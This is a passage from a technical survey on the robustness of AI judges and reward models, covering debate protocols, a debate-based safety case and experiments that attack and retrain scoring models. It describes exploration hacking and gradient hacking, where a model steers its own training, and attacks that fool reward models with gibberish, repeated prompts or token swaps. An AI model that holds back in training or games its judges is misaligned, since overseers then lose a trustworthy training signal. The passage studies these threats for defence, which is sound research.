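The law applies to text classifiers only indirectly. A classifier receives tokens as vectors, and changing one token can change its vector a lot, so a small Lipschitz constant does not rule out a large change in score. Nobody has established isoperimetry for the vectors of real text. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without that assumption, but weaker assumptions can weaken the bound. Under one alternative assumption that Bubeck and Sellke consider, the model size needed for a smooth fit falls from $nd$ to $n\sqrt d$.

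The law may also not apply to many reward models because they do not fit the noise in their labels. Suppose annotators choose the better of two responses 75% of the time. If the labels are +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.75, and a judge that predicts the correct average has a mean squared error of 0.75. The law does not constrain such a judge, only one that has memorised which annotators happened to choose the worse response.

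Where the law applies, modern judges may already be large enough. A judge with 3 billion weights and 80,000 comparisons has $p \ge nd$ if the effective dimension is at most 37,500. With 1 billion weights and 26 million comparisons, the limit falls to about 38. Bubeck and Sellke show that training a small judge to copy a large one does not avoid the law, because it improves the bound by at most a logarithmic factor in the large model's size.

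Robustness requires a large enough model, but experiments with text show that size alone does not guarantee it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers of different sizes on 20,000 examples per task and attacked them by adding ten optimised tokens to each input. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against a model with 7.6 million parameters and less than 20% of the time against one with about 12 billion. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was more vulnerable to the attack than one with 124 million.

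Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, attacked three reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. All three were trained on 26 million comparisons and, as far as they knew, without adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust. Inserting an irrelevant sentence into a good response raised its score more often in the larger models.

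### Data needed for accuracy under attack

A judge can need far more training examples to be accurate under attack than to be accurate on ordinary inputs. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved this in 2018 for data from two overlapping normal distributions. If an attacker can shift every feature slightly, the number of examples needed can grow by a factor of order $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

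For example, suppose a judge has 10,000 features, and each one equals the correct label (+1 or −1), possibly with its sign flipped, plus noise with a standard deviation of 5. To learn which signs are flipped, the judge multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average as its weights.

After one training example, the judge's score on a new input averages 10,000 points in the right direction, with a random variation of about 2,600. The judge is almost always correct because the errors in its weights mostly cancel out. But an attacker who shifts each feature by 0.5 can choose the direction of each shift based on that feature's weight, so the errors no longer cancel. The attack moves the score about 20,000 points in the wrong direction, and the judge is almost always wrong. With 25 training examples, the errors in the weights are a fifth as large and the attack moves the score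 by only 5,800 points, so the judge is almost always correct even under attack.

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained text classifiers of different sizes in rounds of 1,000 examples. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness but used more computation. Attackers had an advantage at every size. On spam, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could restore its success rate by less than doubling its own. The advantage shrank as the models grew, and they suggest that it might eventually reverse, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested.

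Training for longer on the same examples can also make a model less robust. Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that an image classifier's accuracy under attack often peaks partway through adversarial training, after which it falls on new images even as it keeps rising on the training images. This is called robust overfitting, and stopping early avoids much of the loss. Bubeck and Sellke see this as support for their law, since a model that stops fitting the training data at the noise level does not have to become less smooth.

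Language-model judges can overfit to a method of attack as well as to particular examples. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model against token swaps chosen using the model's gradients. The success rate of that attack fell from 95% to 68%, but the success rate of swaps proposed by a separate language model fell only from 99% to 97%.

Those experiments do not test for robust overfitting. Tamber and colleagues found that a single pass through the data worked best for their reward model, and they attacked the finished model. Testing for robust overfitting would require training for several passes and comparing attack success on training prompts and new prompts at each checkpoint.

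## Debate theory: limits set by computation

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise models whose work they cannot check directly. One model gives an answer and defends it, another criticises it, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Training is zero-sum, rewarding the winner at the loser's expense. Debate relies on the possibility that a judge who cannot assess a whole answer can still settle a narrow dispute about it.

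*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate over a large code change. The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code traces the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that calls a library. The coding model cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the production system runs a different version. A person can check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

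### What optimal debaters could prove

A limited judge can accept a solution from a model it does not trust if the solution is easy to check, as with the divisor 83 of 8051 in the earlier prover-verifier example.

Debate extends this to claims that no short solution can prove. In Go, Black has a winning position if Black has a move such that, for every reply by White, Black has a further move, and so on until a final board that anyone can score. Nobody could examine every line of play, but one game between perfect players shows who had the winning position. A debate has the same structure. The model proposing answer $y$ to question $x$ can win against any critic if

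$$\exists c_1\,\forall c_2\,\exists c_3\,\forall c_4\cdots\exists c_{2n-1}\,\forall c_{2n}:\quad v(x,y,c_1,\dots,c_{2n}) = \text{true}.$$

The proposer makes the odd-numbered arguments, the critic makes the even-numbered ones, and $v$ is the judge's quick check of the finished transcript. For a suitable $v$, the statement is true exactly when $y$ is correct. If the number of rounds can grow as a power of the question's length, debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory but possibly enormous time. Allowing cross-examination extends this to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be exponentially long.

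Debate can settle a dispute over a long calculation by having the judge check a single step. Suppose Alice adds up 1,024 invoices and gets the wrong total because, at invoice 700, she wrote 48,310 + 275 = 48,685, which is 100 too high. Bob has added them up too. Alice states her running total after invoice 512. It matches Bob's, so he disputes the second half. Her total after invoice 768 is 100 too high, so he disputes invoices 513 to 768. Each exchange halves the disputed stretch, and after ten exchanges only invoice 700 is left. The judge does that one addition and finds the error, so Bob wins.

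Alice could also lie about the total after invoice 512, but this would only move the dispute to the first half. That half would start from zero, which both accept, and end at a false total, so it would have to contain a false step. If all her steps were correct, Bob would find no error and Alice would win. A calculation with a million steps needs only twenty exchanges. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) predicts similar logarithmic growth in the number of queries a debate requires, but its proofs assume debaters with unlimited computing power. It leaves open whether the growth stays logarithmic when the debaters' computing power is limited.

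### Obfuscated arguments

Bob won because he could work out every running total himself. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which can arise when the critic cannot check every step. A dishonest debater breaks a false claim into subclaims, at least one of which must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

Alice and Bob debate whether a 600-digit number, the product of two secret primes, is prime. Both know from a fast test that it is not, but the test does not reveal the factors. Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the possible divisors into ten ranges and says that no range contains a divisor. With a small number such as 8051, Bob could point to the range containing 83, but here he would have to factor the 600-digit number, which no known method can do in a realistic time. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten smaller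 ranges, and so on. After six rounds with ten subclaims each, if only one of the possible final subclaims is flawed, random choices have a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about any long, honest argument. Bob could defend the primality test instead, but Alice could then claim that his defence has a flaw somewhere. The problem also arises outside cryptography. Barnes found that people could construct obfuscated arguments in debates about physics questions, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider obfuscation a likely outcome of debate training in some settings.

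Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem in 2024 with a protocol called doubly-efficient debate, in which the debaters write out the full argument in a form a person could check. Under this protocol, an honest debater with limited computing power can always win. But for the code change, the first model would have to document every piece of code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the human-checkable version of a computation can be far too long for a model to produce, even when the model's own version is short.

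### Prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate keeps the short path through a long argument but changes the critic's task. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to give probabilities that Alice cannot show to be wrong. The debate proceeds as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the correct answer is yes. The protocol draws yes or no with that probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
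2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims. The protocol draws one combination and works out whether the claim would then be true.
4. Alice gains if this result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. The amount is proportional to the difference.
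5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with Bob's probability for that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw.

Bob's reward is always the negative of Alice's. The stakes grow by a factor $\rho$ each round, so the longer Bob carries an error forward, the more reward he loses when it is exposed.

Suppose Alice correctly claims that more than half of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 of them do. Let $\rho = 4$, with one round of subclaims before the human check, so the stakes are 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob gives the true probabilities throughout, Alice earns 1/16, or 0.0625. If he starts with a probability of 0.2 instead of 1, her average opening reward falls to 0.0125, but Bob then has two bad options:

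- He can give the true probabilities for the studies. They contradict his 0.2, and Alice gains ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2.
- He can stay consistent by making the majority fail 80% of the time. The subtlest way is to suppose that, in those cases, two of the eight favourable studies are unsound, chosen at random. Each favourable study then has a probability of 0.8. Alice picks one, a person confirms that it supports the drug, and she gains 0.2.

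Alice averages 0.2125 in both cases, so Bob loses less by being honest.

This works because Bob can't undermine the majority without a noticeable error on individual studies. The formal condition, $\rho$-stability, requires that if the probability of each subclaim is off by at most $\epsilon$, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho\epsilon$. Here an error of 0.2 on each favourable study changes the conclusion with probability 0.8, the maximum for $\rho = 4$. An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error.

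A proof that needs all of its 100 steps to be correct is not stable for small $\rho$. Bob can claim that exactly one step is wrong and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 0.99 probability of being correct, so Alice gains only 0.01 when a person confirms the step she picks, even though her proof is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because their protocol cannot distinguish true from false arguments of this kind. The protocol therefore needs stability to accept true arguments, though it can reject false ones without it.

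Bob can use the same tactic against obfuscation. If one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, he gives each a 0.9 probability of being true. If Alice then picks one at random and bets that 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once, so on average she gains nothing.

The general proof shows that, for any fixed strategy of Alice's, Bob has probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth on average. It starts with uniform probabilities and, as long as some test built from Alice's strategy can distinguish them from the correct answers, adjusts them in the direction that the test reveals. The regret bound for online gradient descent limits the number of adjustments. However, every adjustment uses the correct answers, which would take exponential computation to obtain, so the proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but gives no practical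 way to find it.

With $d$ rounds of subclaims, the theorem guarantees two things. An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim, and whose argument is stable, averages at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ against any Bob. And for every strategy of Alice's, some Bob of limited size holds her average to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ can be made smaller by giving Bob more computation. The bound on his size includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per round. This is 512 for three subclaims but about 69 billion for twelve, so the guarantee is practical only for arguments with few subclaims per round.

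Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that, at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers correctly with probability above $1-5\epsilon$. In the prover-verifier games described earlier, the verifier had to lead. The conditions are strict, since with $\rho = 4$, five rounds and $\epsilon = 0.01$, Alice is guaranteed to be right more than 95% of the time only if neither player could gain more than about 0.0000024 by changing strategy. Stability and Alice's ability to answer every subclaim must also each hold on all but at most 2.4 questions in a million.

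Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, a form of the timescale separation described earlier.

### Rejecting arguments that are too sensitive

The prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations for the same class of problems. In its protocol, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and states whether each is true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors in these statements. If it is too sensitive, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches the person's judgment.

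The calculation assigns each subclaim a weight of zero or more, and any set of errors that would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1. Bob looks for the weights that minimize the sum of all the weights. This minimum is the argument's fractional block sensitivity, which equals the smallest $\rho$ for which the argument is $\rho$-stable.

If Alice says that 8 of 12 studies support the drug, the majority fails only if at least two of those eight statements are false. Bob can give each statement a weight of ½, for a total of 4. If there is no majority, a random choice among the eight finds a false statement with probability at least 1/4. If she says that only 50 of 99 papers support her, a single error overturns the majority. Each of the 50 statements then needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50, and she loses under any lower limit.

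Bob only needs to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion. He does not need to know which ones are false, so obfuscation gives Alice no advantage. An honest Alice wins every debate if she can solve every subclaim and keep each step's sensitivity at or below $\rho$. If her original answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ whatever she does. Honest play is therefore a dominant strategy for both players, so neither needs to predict the other's strategy. The guarantee holds for each question separately.

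A single debate may still provide little evidence. With $\rho = 4$ and five rounds, the theorem guarantees only a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a wrong answer. Raising this to 99% takes about 4,700 debates. That is much less work than checking all 248,832 final claims in an argument with twelve subclaims per step, but a liar could win nearly every debate. Li and colleagues suggest that dominant strategies are easier to train than Stackelberg equilibria, but their theorems do not cover training.

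Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, all the final claims are different, and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts. Any checker that is right 99% of the time then needs at least $0.98\rho^d$ verdicts, or about 1,000 in this example. This holds even if an honest Bob helps and the whole argument is visible. A better protocol would have to use some structure in human judgement, and they think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" behind it.

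### Whether debaters can learn to win

All these results concern whether good strategies exist, but training also has to find them. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory largely ignored this problem. They expect models to outperform people mainly by learning facts about the world that people have not learned, rather than by solving worst-case computational problems. This would make learning central to any theory of supervision.

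In this setting, questions arrive one at a time. A proposer suggests an answer, the debaters exchange arguments, and the judge gives a verdict. The debaters know a set of possible judges but not which one they face, and they never see the correct answer. A wrong proposed answer counts as a mistake, whatever the verdict.

In one of their examples, a proposer can keep winning with a wrong answer. The same yes-or-no question is asked every round, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. The good argument always leads the judge to the correct answer, while the bad one leads the judge to give whatever answer the critic names. The proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and changes them only after a loss. If the critic always agrees with the proposer, there is a ¼ probability that the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the bad argument, wins every round, and never learns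 that it is wrong. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at least a quarter of the number of rounds.

Under the usual worst-case objective, even a critic who always agrees does as well as any other, because in the worst case the proposer always has an irrefutable argument and every critic loses every round. Lechner and colleagues propose counting only the critic's losses in rounds it could have won, a count they call the critic's regret. Here, the critic minimises regret by always disagreeing, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however long the debate continues. In general, when every verdict is accurate, the total number of mistakes is at most the critic's regret plus the proposer's losses.

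This objective can also fail. In another example, the judge's verdict on one question immediately reveals the correct answer. The correct answers to all other questions are already known, but the argument that convinces the judge varies arbitrarily from question to question, so the proposer may lose half the time whatever it does. A proposer that keeps guessing on the question whose answer it could learn also loses half the time, so it has the best possible worst-case score despite being wrong in half the rounds. Debaters who cooperate make at most one mistake.

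Lechner and colleagues' positive results assume cooperative debaters, which both try to find the correct answer. They define the debate learning dimension, which is calculated from a tree of possible questions, debates and verdicts. It equals the lowest limit on mistakes that a deterministic pair of cooperating debaters can guarantee. Irving, Christiano and Amodei instead set the models against each other so that the judge would not have to trust either. Lechner and colleagues also don't consider whether gradient training of neural networks would find the optimal learning strategy.

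A debater's error rate may stay several times higher than the judge's. If a class of judges has dimension $d$ and $k$ verdicts are wrong, a randomised cooperative strategy makes at most $16kd$ mistakes on average. For some classes, every strategy makes a number of mistakes proportional to $kd$. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, where the learner sees labels and $k$ of them are false, the number of mistakes beyond $k$ grows only as $\sqrt{k}$, so the error rate approaches the rate of false labels.

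### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case argues from evidence that a system is safe enough for one specific use. In this sketch, the system is an agent that does AI research inside a company, in an isolated datacentre that developers regularly reset. The case requires debate training to reach an approximate global equilibrium, where neither model could gain much by switching to any other policy, even one very different from its own.

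To support this, a developer would first need a proof that models with realistic computing power can be at such an equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues expected the then-unpublished prover-estimator debate to provide this proof, but said it was unclear whether polynomial-time algorithms could construct the debaters. The published proof does not resolve this, because its construction of Bob requires the correct answers.

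The developer would then have to show that training had converged to a local equilibrium. The proposed evidence is diminishing returns from further training and outputs that look roughly reasonable. This evidence is weak because training can also settle at stationary points that are not equilibria, as in the earlier two-player examples.

A separate claim is that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one. Buhl and colleagues offer what they call weak evidence for this, which is that efficient algorithms exist for tabular Stackelberg games. They acknowledge that debate between language models is not tabular and that they have no good evidence that gradient descent won't stop at a poor local solution. The equilibrium could also be slow to reach, because a model may need a very large argument tree to defend, step by step, knowledge it learned as a rule of thumb.

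A model might also manipulate its own training through exploration hacking, where it avoids strategies that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces them. For example, a debater could consistently leave out a strong counterargument. Buhl and colleagues consider this the main threat to reaching the global equilibrium, but they describe that judgement as mostly a hunch and leave the space for supporting evidence blank. They do not know how to obtain robust guarantees against exploration hacking, and call this a major gap.

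They suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob. If Alice's reward does not fall significantly, this is some evidence that she was not holding back. The test resembles the frozen-opponent test that Farnia and Ozdaglar applied to adversarial networks, but it works only if Bob himself explores fully. They also suggest sampling many answers from a trusted model to estimate how much reward the debaters are missing, and deliberately creating models that hack exploration to test whether countermeasures work.

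In gradient hacking, a model uses knowledge of its training process to steer its own weight updates. Buhl and colleagues assume, without offering a test, that the system is not superhuman enough to do this, so this part of their argument would not cover much more capable systems.

Even a global equilibrium would ensure correct answers only if the judge's verdicts on the final claims were reliable. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, but systematic human biases would not. A debater could also use a word in different senses in different parts of the argument. A human judge who sees only the last subclaim would miss the inconsistency, and prover-estimator debate has no rule against such shifts in meaning.

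Because some errors would remain, the safety case covers only settings where a few bad actions cannot cause serious harm, and it requires debate training to continue throughout deployment. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

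## Experiments that attack a scoring model and retrain it

Debate gives the judge an easier question, but a more common approach keeps the same question and trains an ordinary reward model or classifier on its own mistakes. Six experiments from 2025 and 2026 test all or part of the attack-and-retrain loop described earlier, in which developers relabel the responses that an attacker finds and retrain the judge on them. Relabelling is the hardest step, because developers who had an easy and reliable way to recognise bad responses could use it as the judge.

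### Gold reward models

Evaluating the loop also requires knowing the true quality of thousands of responses at many points in training, and human labels on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score. The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

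They optimised by reinforcement learning and also by best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the gold score starts at 0, their measurements fit

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and their values depend on the method. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$ and the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when choosing among about 1,400 responses and falls to 1.16 when choosing among 60,000. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up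 to $n = 60{,}000$.

Simple noise in the proxy score cannot fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score would rise on average by half as much as the proxy score and would never fall.

In these experiments, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. More training data for the proxy helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. But as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, Gao and colleagues fitted no explicit law for dataset size, so a developer cannot work out how many extra labels would allow a given amount of optimisation.

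A gold model lets researchers locate the point where reward hacking begins, which would be very hard with human labels. However, it measures only how far one reward model departs from another. If the gold model also scores a nonsensical response highly, the experiment counts that response as an improvement, which is a real risk because the gold model and the proxies have similar architectures. The gold labels are also perfectly consistent, unlike those of human annotators. The set-up is therefore good for comparing training methods under identical conditions, but a method that does well in it may still fail with human annotators.

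### An attacker trained against two reward models

Bukharin and colleagues carried out the full loop with a method they call Adv-RM. They train an attacker policy by reinforcement learning against two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$. Both scores are normalised to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a response to prompt $x$ scores above a threshold $T(x)$ on the target, the attacker's reward is

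$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y).$$

The threshold is the average score that the target gives to an ordinary model's responses. When a response scores below it, the attacker's reward is much lower but still increases with $R_1$, which pushes the response back towards the threshold.

The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. It has to be large so that the attacker learns to write responses that the second model scores low. For example, a response that scores 5 on the target and 2 on the second model has the same difference, 3, as one that scores 1 and −2, even though both models score the first response highly. With $\lambda = 10$, the first response gets a reward of −15 and the second gets 21. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the success rate in a gold-model test fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold, it fell to zero, presumably because the attacker could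 get its reward with text that both models scored low.

A filter then keeps only the responses that score above the threshold and whose disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. Each round adds about 1,000 of these to the original dataset, each paired with an ordinary response that has an above-average score and is marked as preferred. A new reward model then trains from scratch on the expanded dataset.

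In the gold-model test, the target and the gold model had the same training data and differed only in random seed. An attack succeeded if the target scored the response above average while the gold model scored it almost two standard deviations below average. The attacker succeeded on 93% of its training prompts and all 128 test prompts, with four attempts at each. TextFooler, an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, never succeeded by this standard.

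Bukharin and colleagues also attacked three of the leading reward models of the time. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of responses for each method, without knowing which method had produced which response. Two language models compared responses for 128 prompts. The table gives the share of attacks in which each judge agreed that the attacked reward model had preferred the worse response.

| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
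|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

They summarise these results as success rates above 80%, which is roughly right for the human verdicts. The 24% is harder to interpret, partly because the language models had to prefer the same response in both orders of presentation, so inconsistent verdicts counted against the attack. Bukharin and colleagues also suggest that adversarial responses may fool language-model judges. If so, an evaluation by Llama 405B alone would have missed most of the Llama-Nemotron failures.

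The weaknesses were crude. The Skywork model rewarded responses that repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron accepted gibberish in the middle of a long text, and Nemotron-4 gave high scores to text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to other models, and those on the two Nemotron models did not transfer to each other. This limited transfer is less reassuring than it sounds, because Llama-Nemotron was the second model in the attack on Nemotron-4, and the attacker was trained to write responses that Llama-Nemotron scored low.

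### Disagreement as a sign of error

The method relies on reward models disagreeing more about low-quality responses. Bukharin and colleagues checked this against the gold score. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on the attacker's responses. Disagreement therefore accounted for about 0.25% of the variation in quality among ordinary responses and 49% among the attacker's (the squares of the correlations).

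Some developers subtract a penalty for disagreement from the reward while a policy trains. These correlations suggest that the penalty mostly adds noise as long as the policy produces ordinary text. Extreme disagreement is more informative, but it does not show which model is wrong. The target gave similar scores to both sets of responses, so the high disagreement in the second set came mostly from the second model's low scores. The attack relies on the second model being right when it gives these low scores, and the −0.70 supports that assumption only for responses the attack finds.

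Formenti and colleagues tested the same idea on a larger set of comparisons. They trained five preference models on separate parts of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and responses, using a language model's preferences in place of human ones. Then they sorted 37,614 held-out comparisons by the variance of the five predictions. The ensemble's average prediction was right 92.0% of the time in the tenth with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the time in the tenth with the highest. A randomly chosen error had higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so variance is a real but moderate signal of error.

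Next they trained the leader and follower in their disagreement game. The convergence theorem described earlier applies to an idealised version of this game. They flagged any comparison whose variance was above the 90th percentile for the untrained policies. Of all the comparisons the trained policies generated, 9.6% were both flagged and wrong, compared with 4.4% for the untrained policies.

Human labels cost more than generated text, though, and the untrained policies yielded more errors per label. Of the trained policies' flagged comparisons, 29.7% were errors, compared with 34.3% of all the untrained policies' comparisons, flagged or not. Only about a tenth of the untrained policies' comparisons were flagged, so the 4.4% implies an error rate of roughly 44% among the flagged ones. An annotator would therefore find more errors per label by labelling those, though this requires generating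 more text. Playing the game might still reveal errors that matter more once a policy trains against the judge, but the experiments did not test this.

Adv-RM's reward steers the attacker away from errors that both reward models share, so the loop never corrects them. If both models give a terrible response a score of 2, the attacker earns 2 − 10 × 2 = −18 with $\lambda = 10$, less than the −4.5 it earns for a mediocre response that both score at 0.5. Shared errors are likely when the models are trained on the same labels. If annotators favoured long answers, every model trained on their choices may overrate length, whatever its random seed. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Even an unrelated second model helps only if its errors differ from the target's.

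### When an attack stops working

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of retraining, when Adv-RM's attack no longer succeeded. The retrained reward model may have become robust, but the attacker may instead have settled at a stationary point that was not its best response, or the remaining errors may be ones that both reward models share. Rare errors are also easy to miss, because an attack that failed on all 128 prompts could still have a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, and a policy writes far more than 128 responses during training.

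In their experiments, adding more than about 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policy worse. They attribute this to the judge overfitting to examples that are not very diverse, which suggests that the attacker finds a narrow range of errors.

Tamber and colleagues point out that the Adv-RM study did not test its retrained judges against standard attacks. They run such tests on a reward model with 3 billion parameters and on two kinds of search-engine model. They assume that misspelling a response, swapping its tokens or inserting an irrelevant sentence should never raise its score, and they add a term to the training loss that penalises any such rise. This needs no annotators, but an edit could occasionally improve a response, in which case its score should rise.

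Tamber and colleagues use a single edit in training but search much harder when they attack. The attack starts from a rejected response, tries 256 edited versions at each step, keeps the best 16 and continues for up to 512 steps. It succeeds if an edited version outscores the good response to the same prompt. They found that smaller searches made the same models look misleadingly robust.

Resistance to one kind of attack often failed to carry over to another. An irrelevant sentence raised the original reward model's score in 2.33% of cases. Training on inserted sentences reduced this to 0.03%, but training on token swaps chosen from the model's gradients reduced it only to 2.04%. Combining four kinds of training gave the broadest protection:

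| Attack | Success before training | Success after combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelled, repeated or reordered text | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps chosen from gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Swaps proposed by a separate language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The third attack, which was not used in training, still nearly always worked, though it needed 83 edits on average instead of 49, with failed attempts counted as 512. A developer who had tested only with inserted sentences would have concluded that the judge was almost perfectly robust.

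### Labels inferred from how a text was made

Three other methods avoid comparing reward models and infer each label from how the text came about.

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) use the reward model to steer another model's writing. To find good responses that score too low, they start with a policy trained on human preferences. At each position, they choose from its most probable next tokens one that lowers the reward model's score while keeping the text fluent. To find bad responses that score too high, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and choose tokens that raise the score. They label each response good or bad according to which policy wrote it. Unlike Adv-RM, this method also looks for good responses that the reward model underrates.

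Pathmanathan and Huang applied it to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already ranked most confidently. They added the variants that reversed the ranking to the training data and retrained the model. When another language model padded, repeated or misspelled parts of the test responses, the retrained reward models lost less accuracy on average than the originals, though they did slightly worse when harmful words were in capitals. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.28% to 62.69% on one dataset and from 68.75% to 67.01% on the other. Each test had only 512 pairs, so these drops could be due to chance. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the retrained models are robust to every change of wording.

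Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a safety classifier called DuoGuard in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*. A generator rewrites labelled examples in a chosen language, and each new text keeps the label of the original. They train the generator to produce texts that the classifier mislabels. In every round, they add only the mislabelled texts to the training data and retrain the classifier from scratch.

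Inherited labels are risky in this loop because the generator may change a text's meaning. Suppose it writes 1,000 texts and 5% of them change meaning, so that a harmful request becomes harmless or the reverse. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would correctly disagree with the inherited label on about 48 of the changed texts and wrongly disagree on about 48 of the others. Half of the texts added to the training data would then have false labels. With a classifier that is right 99% of the time, that share rises to 84%. The problem is worse because the generator is also rewarded for changing the meaning. Pathmanathan and Huang's method carries the same risk, since steering a good policy towards low scores may produce a response that really is bad. Deng and colleagues filter their generated data, and Pathmanathan and Huang had two language models check whether their variants still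 fitted the label.

DuoGuard has only 0.5 billion parameters, but its F1 score across six benchmarks in four languages was about 10% higher on average than those of larger classifiers. F1 falls with both missed harmful texts and false alarms. The benchmarks are fixed sets of examples, so this result shows that the generated data were useful for training but does not measure resistance to a new attacker. Deng and colleagues also prove that their game converges to a Nash equilibrium with a suitable KL penalty, but the proof treats both players as unrestricted probability distributions.

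*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a program to check each generated text. A process reward model scores the individual steps of a solution, in this case to a mathematics problem. The generator takes a correct step from a reference solution and alters it. The program then compares the altered step with the original, using rules about algebra, numbers and units, to determine whether it is still correct. The generator earns 1 point if the altered step is wrong and the reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the reward model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct.

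The generator's errors became subtler during training. In a problem about a die that changes after the first roll, it initially miscounted the odd numbers. Later it correctly calculated the chance of rolling a 2 as 1/3 in one case and 1/6 in the other, but then took their plain average, 1/4. The first case has a probability of 1/3, so the correct answer is 2/9.

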